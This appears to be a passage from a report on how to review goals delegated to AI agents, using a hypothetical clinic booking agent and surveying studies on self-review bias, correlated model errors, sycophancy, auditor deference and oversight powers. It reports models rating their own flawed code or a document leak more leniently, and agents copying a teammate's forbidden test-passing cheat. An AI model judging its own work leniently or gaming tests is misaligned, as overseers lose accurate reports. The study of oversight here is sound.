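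When OpenAI's GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it rated the failing fix above the passing one in about 1 of 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (8 of 100 pairs) when the code appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 (11 of 100) when the model rated the code in the same reply. It fell mainly because the model rated failing fixes higher than it had in a new conversation.

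Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as something the model itself had done.

Merely stating who had written the code typically changed ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. In Trouche's experiment, by contrast, people judged their own arguments more harshly when they believed a stranger had written them. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help either.

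Testing a reviewer on somebody else's work can make self-review look more reliable than it is, so a company could easily overlook the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same conversational formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar preference when six models checked their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

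Both studies examined judgments about the quality or risk of a piece of work, but not about whether the work was worth doing. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks, and they warn that the effect in long, realistic ones is unknown. At month six, the clinic's agent would be reviewing a target it had been instructed to pursue since January, in a conversation full of letters it had written.

### The same model in a fresh session

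Copying the work into a new conversation mostly avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. It's less clear how much this helps a model find errors nobody has pointed out. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews from 0 to 100% using F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its reported errors that match planted ones.

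Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%). But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session could easily be chance. Song first reported that the fresh session was clearly better than both, but withdrew part of the claim after finding one set of records that could not be verified. Each arrangement missed more than 70% of the planted errors on average.

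In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review finished code without telling them who wrote it. Half of the code was wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

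These results look much worse than an AUROC of 0.99, probably because the wrong code was harder to recognise. An agent had already submitted each piece as finished, so most of the obvious mistakes were gone. The clinic's board is in a similar position, since it reviews the target after the agent has reported success.

Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. When an agent got a message that verification had failed, it repaired a third to a half of its mistakes in one attempt. Starting a fresh session without the message did not help. In tests with two of the models, naming the failed test once helped as much as repeating the bare message for about three rounds. The study explicitly covers only whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it does what the user wanted. Still, it suggests that a fact from outside helps more than a fresh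 look. For the clinic, that fact is the referral count from the family doctors.

A fresh session also depends on whoever prepares its material. If the booking agent writes the summary, the new session starts with the old session's account of events.

### A different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. It measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family than the model that answered, smaller when both came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were also more likely to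 accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

But models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

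Chen (2026) supports the same conclusion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors, which is the r in the formula for two reviewers' misses, was 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones. Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation by only 0.07 on the easier set and 0.02 on the harder one.

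Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for k judges with an average correlation r is:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number of independent judges among the nine models is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.39 could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

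Even these correlations can understate the risk that every reviewer misses the same thing. Chen gave 67 models a set of 330 maths problems, and every model failed on the same 17. That is about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although the ratio is uncertain with so few problems.

Those studies all used questions with correct answers. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which requires more judgement. The models' ratings again differed from a human's in similar ways. Some of this similarity may come from the human's ratings, because an unusual one makes every model look wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts, which matter here because a principal deciding whether to re-approve work has to predict what will happen if it continues. The errors of three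 older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that they will judge differently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than an auditor from the same family did. The largest improvement came from pairing two models of the same family, one reluctant to commit and one decisive. Selecting models for how differently they behave helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups selected this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 by majority vote, compared with 15.4 for similar groups that were not.

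Majority votes can also overrule a correct objection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. If the clinic's board uses several models, it should read every objection instead of counting votes.

A second experiment, reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), is closer to ordinary review. It used the same 150 planted errors and added models from other developers as reviewers. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

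The improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the original model's two reviews combined, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The two reviewers in the mixed pair missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent, which gives an r of about 0.3 by the earlier formula. The records of the original model's reviews can be only partly verified, and the reviewers checked code and documents, not goals.

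Outside models also lacked context. About 9% of their false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, most often when they flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. A different model at the clinic might similarly flag a local referral rule it had never encountered.

### Errors and reputations in research papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older open-weight models on 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models found 12.1% of the errors. A short instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%.

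The models' overall scores were even less useful. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. The clinic's board would learn almost nothing from a model's score of 7, so it would do better to ask for specific objections, with the evidence for each.

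The authors' standing made no difference. One model gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to papers labelled with famous institutions and 7.38 to papers labelled with obscure ones. The models did better here than the Scottish radiologists, who seemed to defer to more experienced colleagues. But the papers' authors weren't giving the models instructions, whereas a director who asks an AI system to review her own target is both the author and the user.

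### Whether a model questions the user's goal

A model can find every mistake in a plan and still accept the aim behind it. Researchers have begun to score acceptance of a user's aim separately from factual agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) classes advice as unchallenging if it works within the user's view of the problem to help achieve the stated goal. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for a strong challenge to the user's framing, to 5, for full acceptance. If someone asks how to speak their mind without regrets, praising their assertiveness counts as acceptance, while asking why they want this counts as a challenge.

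Both sets of scoring instructions warn the grader that challenges are uncommon. This expectation is built into the test, so it isn't evidence of how often models go along with a bad goal. The examples are also personal questions, and a challenge can be wrong.

On this scale, the score depends heavily on the question. If the director asks, "How can we get the average below 40 days?", a list of methods scores 5, however good the methods are. The board avoids this in its brief to the manager by asking whether the clinic should aim for a lower average at all.

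Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, come closest to testing a decision about whether to continue. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the investment scenario from Staw's 1976 experiment. When the model had made the first choice itself, it put an average of 23% of the new money into its chosen division if that division had failed, and 72% if it had recovered. The students in Staw's experiment had given their failing divisions 65%.

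This seems to conflict with the bias towards a model's own work, possibly because the bad results were stated plainly, whereas the models that rated their own code had to find the flaw themselves. Staw's experiment is also famous, so the model may have learned the expected answer from accounts of it.

In another version, the model advised a finance executive who wanted to reinvest. It backed the plan in none of 500 trials when the executive's division had done badly, and in only 28 of 500 when the division had recovered. Its opposition after bad results is therefore weak evidence that it was willing to challenge the user. An adviser who opposes nearly every reinvestment is about as informative as a devil's advocate, who is assigned to object.

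The model's role strongly affected its decisions. When Barkett and colleagues had it play an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and had his reputation and stock options riding on it, the model gave that division an average of 69% of the money. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. The paper gives the same numbers for the escalation rate and for the average share that went to one of the divisions, so it's unclear what the researchers counted. Even so, the clinic should avoid asking the reviewer and the booking agent for a joint recommendation.

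### A person with an AI assistant

None of these experiments gave a person an AI assistant and asked them to judge a goal, so the evidence for this arrangement is indirect. The best argument for it is that people's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the right answers were defined by the majority view of the same pool of annotators.

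People and models could also divide the work. Alharbi recommends using current models to generate comments under human oversight, but not to score or screen papers. At the clinic, an AI assistant could recalculate the averages, compare the old and new referral forms and list possible objections. The manager could then call a family doctor about the missing patients and judge whether losing them is acceptable.

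As with human second opinions, the manager should write a judgement on the first packet before opening the assistant's report. Otherwise the report may influence the manager's judgement, and the board may not get two independent opinions.

### Four reviews of the clinic's target

Suppose that the board tries each arrangement at month six. The results in the table are guesses based on the evidence above.

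| Reviewer | Material | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The booking agent | Its own reports, letters and reasons | It reports that the average has fallen from 47.5 days to 40 and recommends continuing |
| The same model in a fresh session | The first packet | It notices that half of the routine referrals have gone, but may accept the agent's explanation if the packet includes one |
| A different model | The first packet | It notices the missing referrals too, and perhaps a problem the first model overlooked |
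| The manager with an AI assistant | The first packet and calls to family doctors | They notice the missing referrals, find out where some of the patients went and judge whether the loss matters |

With this flaw, the packet probably matters more than the choice of model, because the referral counts give the problem away.

The choice of reviewer matters more if the target was wrong from the start, for example if the goal is shorter waits but missed follow-ups do more harm. Models trained on much the same writing about health care may all treat shorter waits as an obvious good, so adding more models as reviewers would help little. A nurse who phones patients after missed follow-ups would be more likely to point out the problem.

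The board should also keep an AI reviewer apart from the agent under review. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The agents were doing the work rather than reviewing it, so the risk that a reviewer would be influenced in the same way is an inference.

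For routine checks, the board could have a different model read an updated first packet each month in a fresh session. Somebody other than the director should write the question, and the model shouldn't exchange messages with the booking agent. If the model needs the agent's records to check a figure, the board can supply the relevant entries without the agent's commentary. The manager would still review the target at months three, six and nine, and could do so earlier if a monthly check turned up a serious objection.

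## Whether an objection is voiced and acted on

By month six, the manager from another clinic has seen the referral counts and knows that half of the routine referrals have disappeared. Patients benefit only once the manager says so plainly and somebody withdraws the letters. Suppose a reviewer notices the flaw in 80 of 100 flawed goals and clearly objects to 60 of them, and the principals act on half of those objections. The review then changes only 30 goals. Better detection would not help with the other 50 flaws the reviewer noticed, because those were missed objections or objections nobody acted on.

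### Reviewers who know the preferred answer

A reviewer may withhold or soften an objection out of deference, even with no money at stake and while still privately thinking the goal is flawed. Much of the experimental evidence on this comes from auditing, where a partner leads the audit but junior staff gather most of the audit evidence.

Knowing the partner's opinion can change how an auditor interprets evidence. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it first interpreted individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with it, and their final judgements were closer to it. Both groups had the same reason to please the partner, so the difference probably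 came from evaluating the evidence with an answer already in mind.

In a second experiment, auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect them to agree more if the subordinates heard the supervisor's view earlier. A clinic director who sends her opinion along with the figures to save time might likewise not realise she is influencing the review.

Confidence in a tool can strengthen the effect. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed a valuation containing planted errors. Each auditor heard that the partner thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that their analysis tool was either more or less sophisticated than others. Those who believed the partner wanted less scepticism gave too much weight to evidence on the partner's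 side, but only if they thought the tool was sophisticated. A manager who uses an AI assistant could have the same problem if the board has praised the assistant's abilities.

Other auditors notice a problem and keep quiet. *Team-Oriented Leadership and Auditors' Willingness to Raise Audit Issues* (Nelson, Proell and Randel, 2016) reports a survey and four experiments. Auditors were more willing to raise issues that matched their leader's concerns, and more willing to speak to a leader who cared about the team's success than to one who cared about personal advancement. Commitment to the leader helped explain the second result, but fear of repercussions did not. So promising the manager that nobody will retaliate may not be enough to get problems raised.

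In an experiment with 117 staff auditors, Kadous, Proell and colleagues (2018, *It Goes Without Saying*) found that the auditors were less willing to speak up when an issue was ambiguous, and more willing when their leader emphasised learning and personal development over outside rewards such as money. The ambiguity result is worrying for goal reviews because a doubt about a goal is usually more ambiguous than a doubt about an invoice.

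A reviewer may also defer to a group. In *The influence of team consensus and inclusive climate on junior auditors’ conformity* (2025), junior auditors conformed more when a consensus came from senior colleagues than when it came from other juniors, and they felt less comfortable sharing their own risk assessment. A climate that emphasised belonging to the team reduced this effect, while one that emphasised being oneself strengthened it. In *Tekanan pengaruh sosial dalam menjelaskan hubungan moral reasoning*, Faisal studied 92 students in a professional accounting programme. Pressure from superiors made them more willing to approve seriously misstated accounts, as did pressure from peers. Their level of moral reasoning had no detectable effect, though a sample of that size could miss a modest one.

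According to *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, superiors gave worse evaluations to audit staff who investigated a suspicion and found nothing than to staff who behaved identically and found an error. Consulting the superior during the investigation improved the evaluations but did not remove the penalty. Auditors expected the penalty. A reviewer who expects to be judged by results will mention only the flaws they are sure of, and the board will hear about the others too late.

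Softening an objection is less clearly in the reviewer's interest. *It's Not Only What You Say* reports that when a staff member raised an issue assertively, senior auditors gave more thought to following it up and rated the staff member more highly. Yet staff preferred a more passive style because they considered assertiveness risky.

Most of these studies put auditors or accounting students in imaginary situations, and junior auditors depend on their superiors for promotion. The clinic manager works elsewhere and should feel less pressure, although the two may need favours from each other, as doctors who protect their colleagues do. The board can reduce the pressure further by judging each objection on what the manager knew at the time. It can also ask the manager to state the main objection in one sentence that contains no praise for the project.

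### How much people move towards advice

Suppose that the manager objects clearly. The director now has to decide how much to change her mind, which psychologists study with numerical estimates. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

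For example, the director first estimates that the letters and the longer form caused 20 of the 150 missing referrals. The manager estimates 120, and the director changes her answer to 60. Their estimates were 100 apart and she moved hers 40 toward the manager's, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the manager's estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

Her answer is typical. Across 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, the average weight given to advice is 0.39 (margin of error 0.37 to 0.42). It rises to about 0.48 when people believe the advice is of high quality. The true average may be somewhat lower, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the published record and because researchers usually count someone who moves away from the advice as having ignored it.

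Whether 0.39 is too low depends on who is more accurate. If the director and the manager make independent errors and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight on the manager's estimate is:

best weight = D² / (D² + M²)

Here D and M are the typical sizes of the director's and the manager's errors. If the director and manager are equally accurate, the best weight on the manager's advice is 0.5, and using 0.39 instead increases the final answer's typical error by only about 2%. If the director's errors are twice as large as the manager's, the best weight is 0.8, and using 0.39 increases the typical error by about 43%. Discounting advice therefore does the most harm when the adviser is much more accurate than the person advised, which is what a board hopes for when it hires a reviewer.

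An average also hides how individuals behave. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies, separating people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare.

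Compromise is less useful when the choice is to continue or stop. Suppose the director is 90% sure her target is sound, and the manager puts the chance at 30%. If she gives the manager's view a weight of 0.39, about as much as most people give advice, her confidence falls to about 67%. But if she continues with any target she thinks is more likely sound than not, she still continues with this one, and the letters don't change. Her confidence would drop below 50% only if she gave the manager's view a weight of more than two thirds.

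People do not seem to dismiss advice just because it comes from an AI system. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made 2,208 forecasts, some of them after advice from a single source. They gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. The more usual measure, the fraction of the distance they moved toward the advice, was lower, at 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, so weights from different methods are hard to compare.

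Someone else can also settle disagreements between two judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving a person an AI's advice with having the two judge separately and asking a second person to decide when they disagree. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. By the paper's formula, the tie-breaker arrangement is right about 83% of the time. Now suppose an advised person accepts half of the correct advice they receive when they are wrong, and a fifth of the incorrect advice they receive when they are right. That person is right about 79% of the time, and would have to accept roughly 64% of that correct advice to match the tie-breaker arrangement. Correlated errors would reduce the tie-breaker's benefit, but the board could still ask one of its members to decide when the director and the manager disagree.

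### Why reversing can cost a principal trust

A director who is convinced by an objection may still carry on because stopping would make her look unreliable. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested whether people trust someone more for persisting. They recruited 3,888 participants for three preregistered experiments and analysed answers from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

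In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. The executive either spent the money to finish the product or stopped. Participants gave the executive who persisted higher ratings for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference for ability was smaller and could have been due to chance.

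In the second experiment, participants were told that another person, who was in fact fictitious, had faced the same choice. They could send that person any part of a small sum of money. The amount sent would triple, and the other person could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 60% to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had stopped, a relative difference that Dorison and colleagues report as 29%. The effect was fairly small compared with the variation among participants, at about a third of a standard deviation.

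That trust had some basis. In the third experiment, participants chose for themselves whether to persist, and those who persisted returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who stopped. Participants were no more likely to persist when someone would see their choice, so the experiments do not show that people persist to win trust. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already internalized how others would judge them.

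The sums were small, the players met only once, and nobody in the scenario had warned the executive. Observers might think less of someone who ignored a reviewer's written objection. Still, the results give the clinic director a plausible reason to keep a target she has praised to the health board. The board could make stopping look more like keeping a promise by having her announce in January how far referrals would have to fall before she dropped the letters.

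### Committees that review clinical trials

In medicine, a data monitoring committee reviews a clinical trial's results at intervals while the trial is running to decide whether it should continue. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors*, such committees date from at least the early 1960s. In 1967, outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health recommended a formal committee to watch for problems with safety, effectiveness and the way a trial was run.

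The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee's members. CTTI (2025), a US partnership that publishes advice on running trials, distinguishes internal committees from external ones, whose members are independent and work outside the sponsor's organisation. An external committee has some protection from capture, but it shares a weakness with auditors because the sponsor usually chooses its members.

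In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers treating them know who is getting the new drug. Often only the committee can see the results for each treatment, and the sponsor normally stays blind so that early results don't affect how people run the trial. The reviewer therefore knows more than the principal about whether the treatment is working. The sponsor would have to overrule the committee without seeing the main evidence, which should make the committee's advice harder to discount. In most delegations, by contrast, the principal sees the same evidence as the reviewer and can interpret it herself.

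Before the first look at the data, the committee and the sponsor agree on boundaries, which are results extreme enough to justify considering a stop. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, each boundary must be stricter than the usual test of significance because the committee looks repeatedly. A p-value is the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if the treatment makes no difference. If a committee looks three times at evenly spaced points and stops whenever the p-value is below 0.05, a useless treatment has about an 11% chance of triggering a stop, compared with 5% for a single look. To avoid this, a common set of boundaries requires a p-value below about 0.0005 at the first look, 0.014 at the second and 0.045 at the last.

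The clinic's rule of pausing the letters when routine referrals fall below 270 a month has the same problem. If the true average is still 300 and referrals arrive independently, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 17. It will fall below 270 by chance in about 4% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is more than one in three. A threshold of 250 would reduce that yearly chance to below 2% and would still catch a fall to 150 immediately. Real referrals vary more than this because of holidays and illness. The board might still prefer 270 for the letters, since a mistaken pause does little harm and a lower threshold could miss a smaller loss.

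A trial committee treats a boundary as guidance rather than a binding rule. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or end the trial, and the sponsor decides. Applied Clinical Trials adds that somebody on the trial's steering committee must have the authority to accept and carry out the recommendation. Otherwise, weeks could pass before anyone acts on good advice, while patients continue to receive a harmful treatment.

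It is hard to tell how often sponsors follow this advice. Committees discuss the results in private, and the public is more likely to hear about a trial that stopped on a committee's advice than about one that continued against it. An overall rate of agreement would also be misleading, and it would be more useful to measure how often sponsors follow recommendations they don't want. If committees recommended continuing in 95 of 100 reviews, sponsors could ignore all five recommendations to stop and still follow the advice 95% of the time.

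These committees come close to reviewing a goal, because they weigh benefits against harms and can advise ending the trial. But they have the advantage of a comparison group and outcomes that everybody agreed in advance to measure. They also have less reason to question whether the trial was worth starting.

### Four powers for a reviewer

The clinic's board could give the manager the power to advise, to require a written reply, to pause the work until somebody answers, or to veto it. These powers differ in what happens if the director disagrees.

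| Power | What happens after an objection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The director considers it and may carry on | She can discount or ignore a correct objection |
| Require a written reply | She may carry on, but must give reasons by a fixed date | Staff time, and replies that avoid the point |
| Pause until answered | The disputed work stops until she or the board replies | Delay, including delay caused by false alarms |
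| Veto | The disputed work stops unless the manager agrees | A mistaken or stubborn reviewer can block a sound goal |

Advice is the least burdensome option, and it leaves the choice with the principal, who knows what she wants. It may also encourage openness, because the manager can mention a small doubt without stopping the project. But the advice experiments suggest that even a principal who listens will often adjust her view too little to change her decision. If she doesn't mention the objection, the board may never learn of it.

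A written reply at least makes that visible. The director should have to say which fact she disputes, or which harm she accepts and why, and the board should read the objection and the reply together. If the rule required only a reply, "We have noted the concern and will monitor referrals" would satisfy it. Israel's office for contrary opinions sends its memos straight to decision makers, but delivering a memo does not oblige anyone to answer it. The weakness of this power is that the work continues while the reply is pending. At 150 lost referrals a month, about another 70 patients would lose an appointment during the two weeks the board has allowed itself for a reply.

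If work pauses while an objection is open, delay no longer favours the person who wants to continue. The board should limit the pause to the disputed work, set a deadline and name someone to settle the dispute. Otherwise, a reviewer could turn the pause into a veto by rejecting every answer. A strong response to objections can also discourage people from raising them. Some lenders, for example, avoided downgrading borrowers when a downgrade would bring intervention. The manager should therefore be able to choose between a comment, a question that needs a reply and a pause.

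A veto is the best way to deal with a principal who won't listen, but it makes the reviewer's mistakes final. In the earlier example of 100 goals, the reviewer objects to 15 of the 20 flawed goals and 8 of the 80 sound ones, and a veto would stop all 23. If the principals could tell which objections were mistaken and acted on the rest, advice alone would work better, because they would stop the 15 flawed goals and keep the 8 sound ones. The case for a veto depends on principals being bad at telling valid objections from mistaken ones, or unwilling to act on the valid ones.

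A veto can also transfer the choice of goal from the principal to the reviewer, even when the reviewer is competent. Suppose the manager rejects the average wait as a target, then the wait for urgent patients, and finally accepts the number of people treated within a month. Although the director proposed every target, the manager has in effect chosen the one the clinic will pursue. The manager does not answer to the clinic's patients or staff for that choice, and may not know what the clinic was trying to achieve.

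One reply is that the principal agreed to the veto in advance, as people do when they require a second signature on large payments. This is convincing for a veto over a particular action or harm, because the principal can still choose any goal that avoids it. It is less convincing for a veto over anything the reviewer considers unwise, because the principal could not have known what she was giving up.

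At the clinic, the manager could have the veto over the letters and the longer form suggested earlier, since the director could still pursue shorter waits in other ways. An objection to the target itself should trigger a limited pause, in which the agent keeps running the bookings but starts nothing new to lower the average wait until the board replies in writing, within the two weeks it has promised. The manager's role could be limited to giving advice on how to run the booking system, because the director knows more about it and a dispute there is more likely to be about execution than the goal.

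## Comparing review arrangements in numbers, and testing whether a review works

Unlike the clinic, a foundation or company with hundreds of delegations can measure how often its reviewers are right and estimate which change to its reviews would help most. All the figures in the example below are invented.

### A thousand delegations

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 delegations, 100 of which have flawed goals. The principals find 20 of the flaws by themselves and correct them all. An outside reviewer examines the same 1,000 goals and finds half of the flaws. The correlation r between the principals' misses and the reviewer's is 0.3.

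Out of 100 flaws, the principals miss 80 and the reviewer misses 50. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the flaws, and the reviewer would catch the other 40 that the principals missed. By the earlier formula, the correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 6%, so both miss 46 flaws and the reviewer catches 80 − 46 = 34 that the principals missed.

The total also depends on how many of these flaws the reviewer voices and the principals act on:

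flawed goals corrected = 20 + (flaws only the reviewer finds × share voiced × share acted on)

| Arrangement | Only the reviewer finds | Voiced | Acted on | Flawed goals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals alone | 0 | | | 20 |
| Outside reviewer | 34 | 100% | 40% | 20 + 13.6 = 33.6 |
| Reviewer with independent errors | 40 | 100% | 40% | 20 + 16 = 36 |
| Outside reviewer, better follow-through | 34 | 100% | 90% | 20 + 30.6 = 50.6 |
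| Captured reviewer | 34 | 50% | 40% | 20 + 6.8 = 26.8 |

In this example, getting principals to act on more objections matters much more than removing the remaining correlation. Full independence would correct 2.4 more flawed goals, the same gain as if principals acted on 47% of objections instead of 40%. Acting on 90% would correct 17 more than acting on 40%. If capture suppresses half of the reviewer's objections, it halves the reviewer's contribution.

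### When independence matters more

The ranking depends on how much room for improvement is left. If the principals already act on 90% of objections, acting on the rest would correct 3.4 more flawed goals, while full independence would correct 5.4 more. The two changes would correct the same number if principals acted on 85%.

Correlation also does limited damage here because the reviewer is much better than the principals at finding flaws. Now suppose that each finds 50 of the 100 flaws, and that r is 0.8. The reviewer then finds only 5 flaws that the principals missed, compared with 25 if their errors were independent. Acting on 40% of the reviewer's objections brings the total corrected to 52, and acting on all of them brings it to 55. With an independent reviewer, acting on only 40% would bring it to 60. An organisation in this position would therefore gain more from finding an independent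 reviewer than from acting on more of the current reviewer's objections. At an r of 0.5, close to the estimate for the Dutch radiologists, the two options are nearly equal. Acting on 90% of the current reviewer's objections brings the total to about 61, compared with 60 from acting on 40% of an independent reviewer's.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar chain in the US food-assistance programme, where software flags possible payment errors and people correct them. The simulation starts with 80% success at each step. When only the AI's flags prompted a review, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either rate fell to 60%. When ordinary review continued alongside the AI, 25 reached it with flagging at 60%, and 24 with correction at 60%. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, but they show that failing to fix flagged errors can do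 as much harm as failing to flag them.

### When a review is worth its cost

An outside reviewer who lacks context will also object to sound goals. If the reviewer objects to 10% of the 900 sound goals, 90 objections are false alarms. Excluding flaws the principals had already found, the reviewer raises 124 objections, of which 34 (27%) are right. Suppose the principals can't tell the right objections from the false alarms and act on 40% of each. They then correct 13.6 more flawed goals and needlessly pause 36 sound ones.

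Let H be the harm avoided by correcting a flawed goal, P the cost of a needless pause, and C the cost of one review. Adding the reviewer is worthwhile if

13.6H > 36P + 1,000C

More generally, the extra flawed goals corrected, times H, must exceed the sound goals paused, times P, plus the goals reviewed, times C. (This leaves out the time that principals spend on objections they reject. If the reviewer has the power to pause work until somebody answers, all 90 false alarms cost a pause.)

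If a review costs $2,000 and a needless pause costs $5,000, the right-hand side is $2.18 million, so the reviewer is worth hiring when a flawed goal does more than about $160,000 of harm. If the principals act on 90% of objections, they needlessly pause 81 sound goals, but the break-even harm still drops to about $79,000.

At these costs, the principals should not ignore any of the objections, even though most are wrong. Acting on an objection pays if the chance that the goal is flawed exceeds P / (P + H), which is about 3% when H is $160,000, and the reviewer's objections are right 27% of the time.

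Most of the cost comes from reviewing goals that turn out to be sound, so the break-even harm depends heavily on the share of flawed goals. If only 10 of the 1,000 goals were flawed and the other rates stayed the same, the break-even harm would be about $1.6 million. An AI system that cost $20 a review and made the same mistakes as the human reviewer would lower the original break-even from $160,000 to about $15,000, and false alarms would then account for 90% of the cost. However, the evidence on AI reviewers gives little reason to assume that they would review goals as well as the human reviewer.

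Self-review is enough when the harm at stake is below the break-even figure. A week's delegation that someone can undo for a few hundred dollars doesn't justify a $2,000 review. Self-review is also enough when the principal already finds nearly every flaw an outsider would, or when a flaw would become obvious quickly, before it did much damage. If an outsider adds little only because the principal ignores objections, the organisation should make sure the principal addresses them instead of dropping the reviewer.

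An organisation can also review only some of its delegations, but an agent's general accuracy is a poor guide to how many need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Rare flaws are easier to miss

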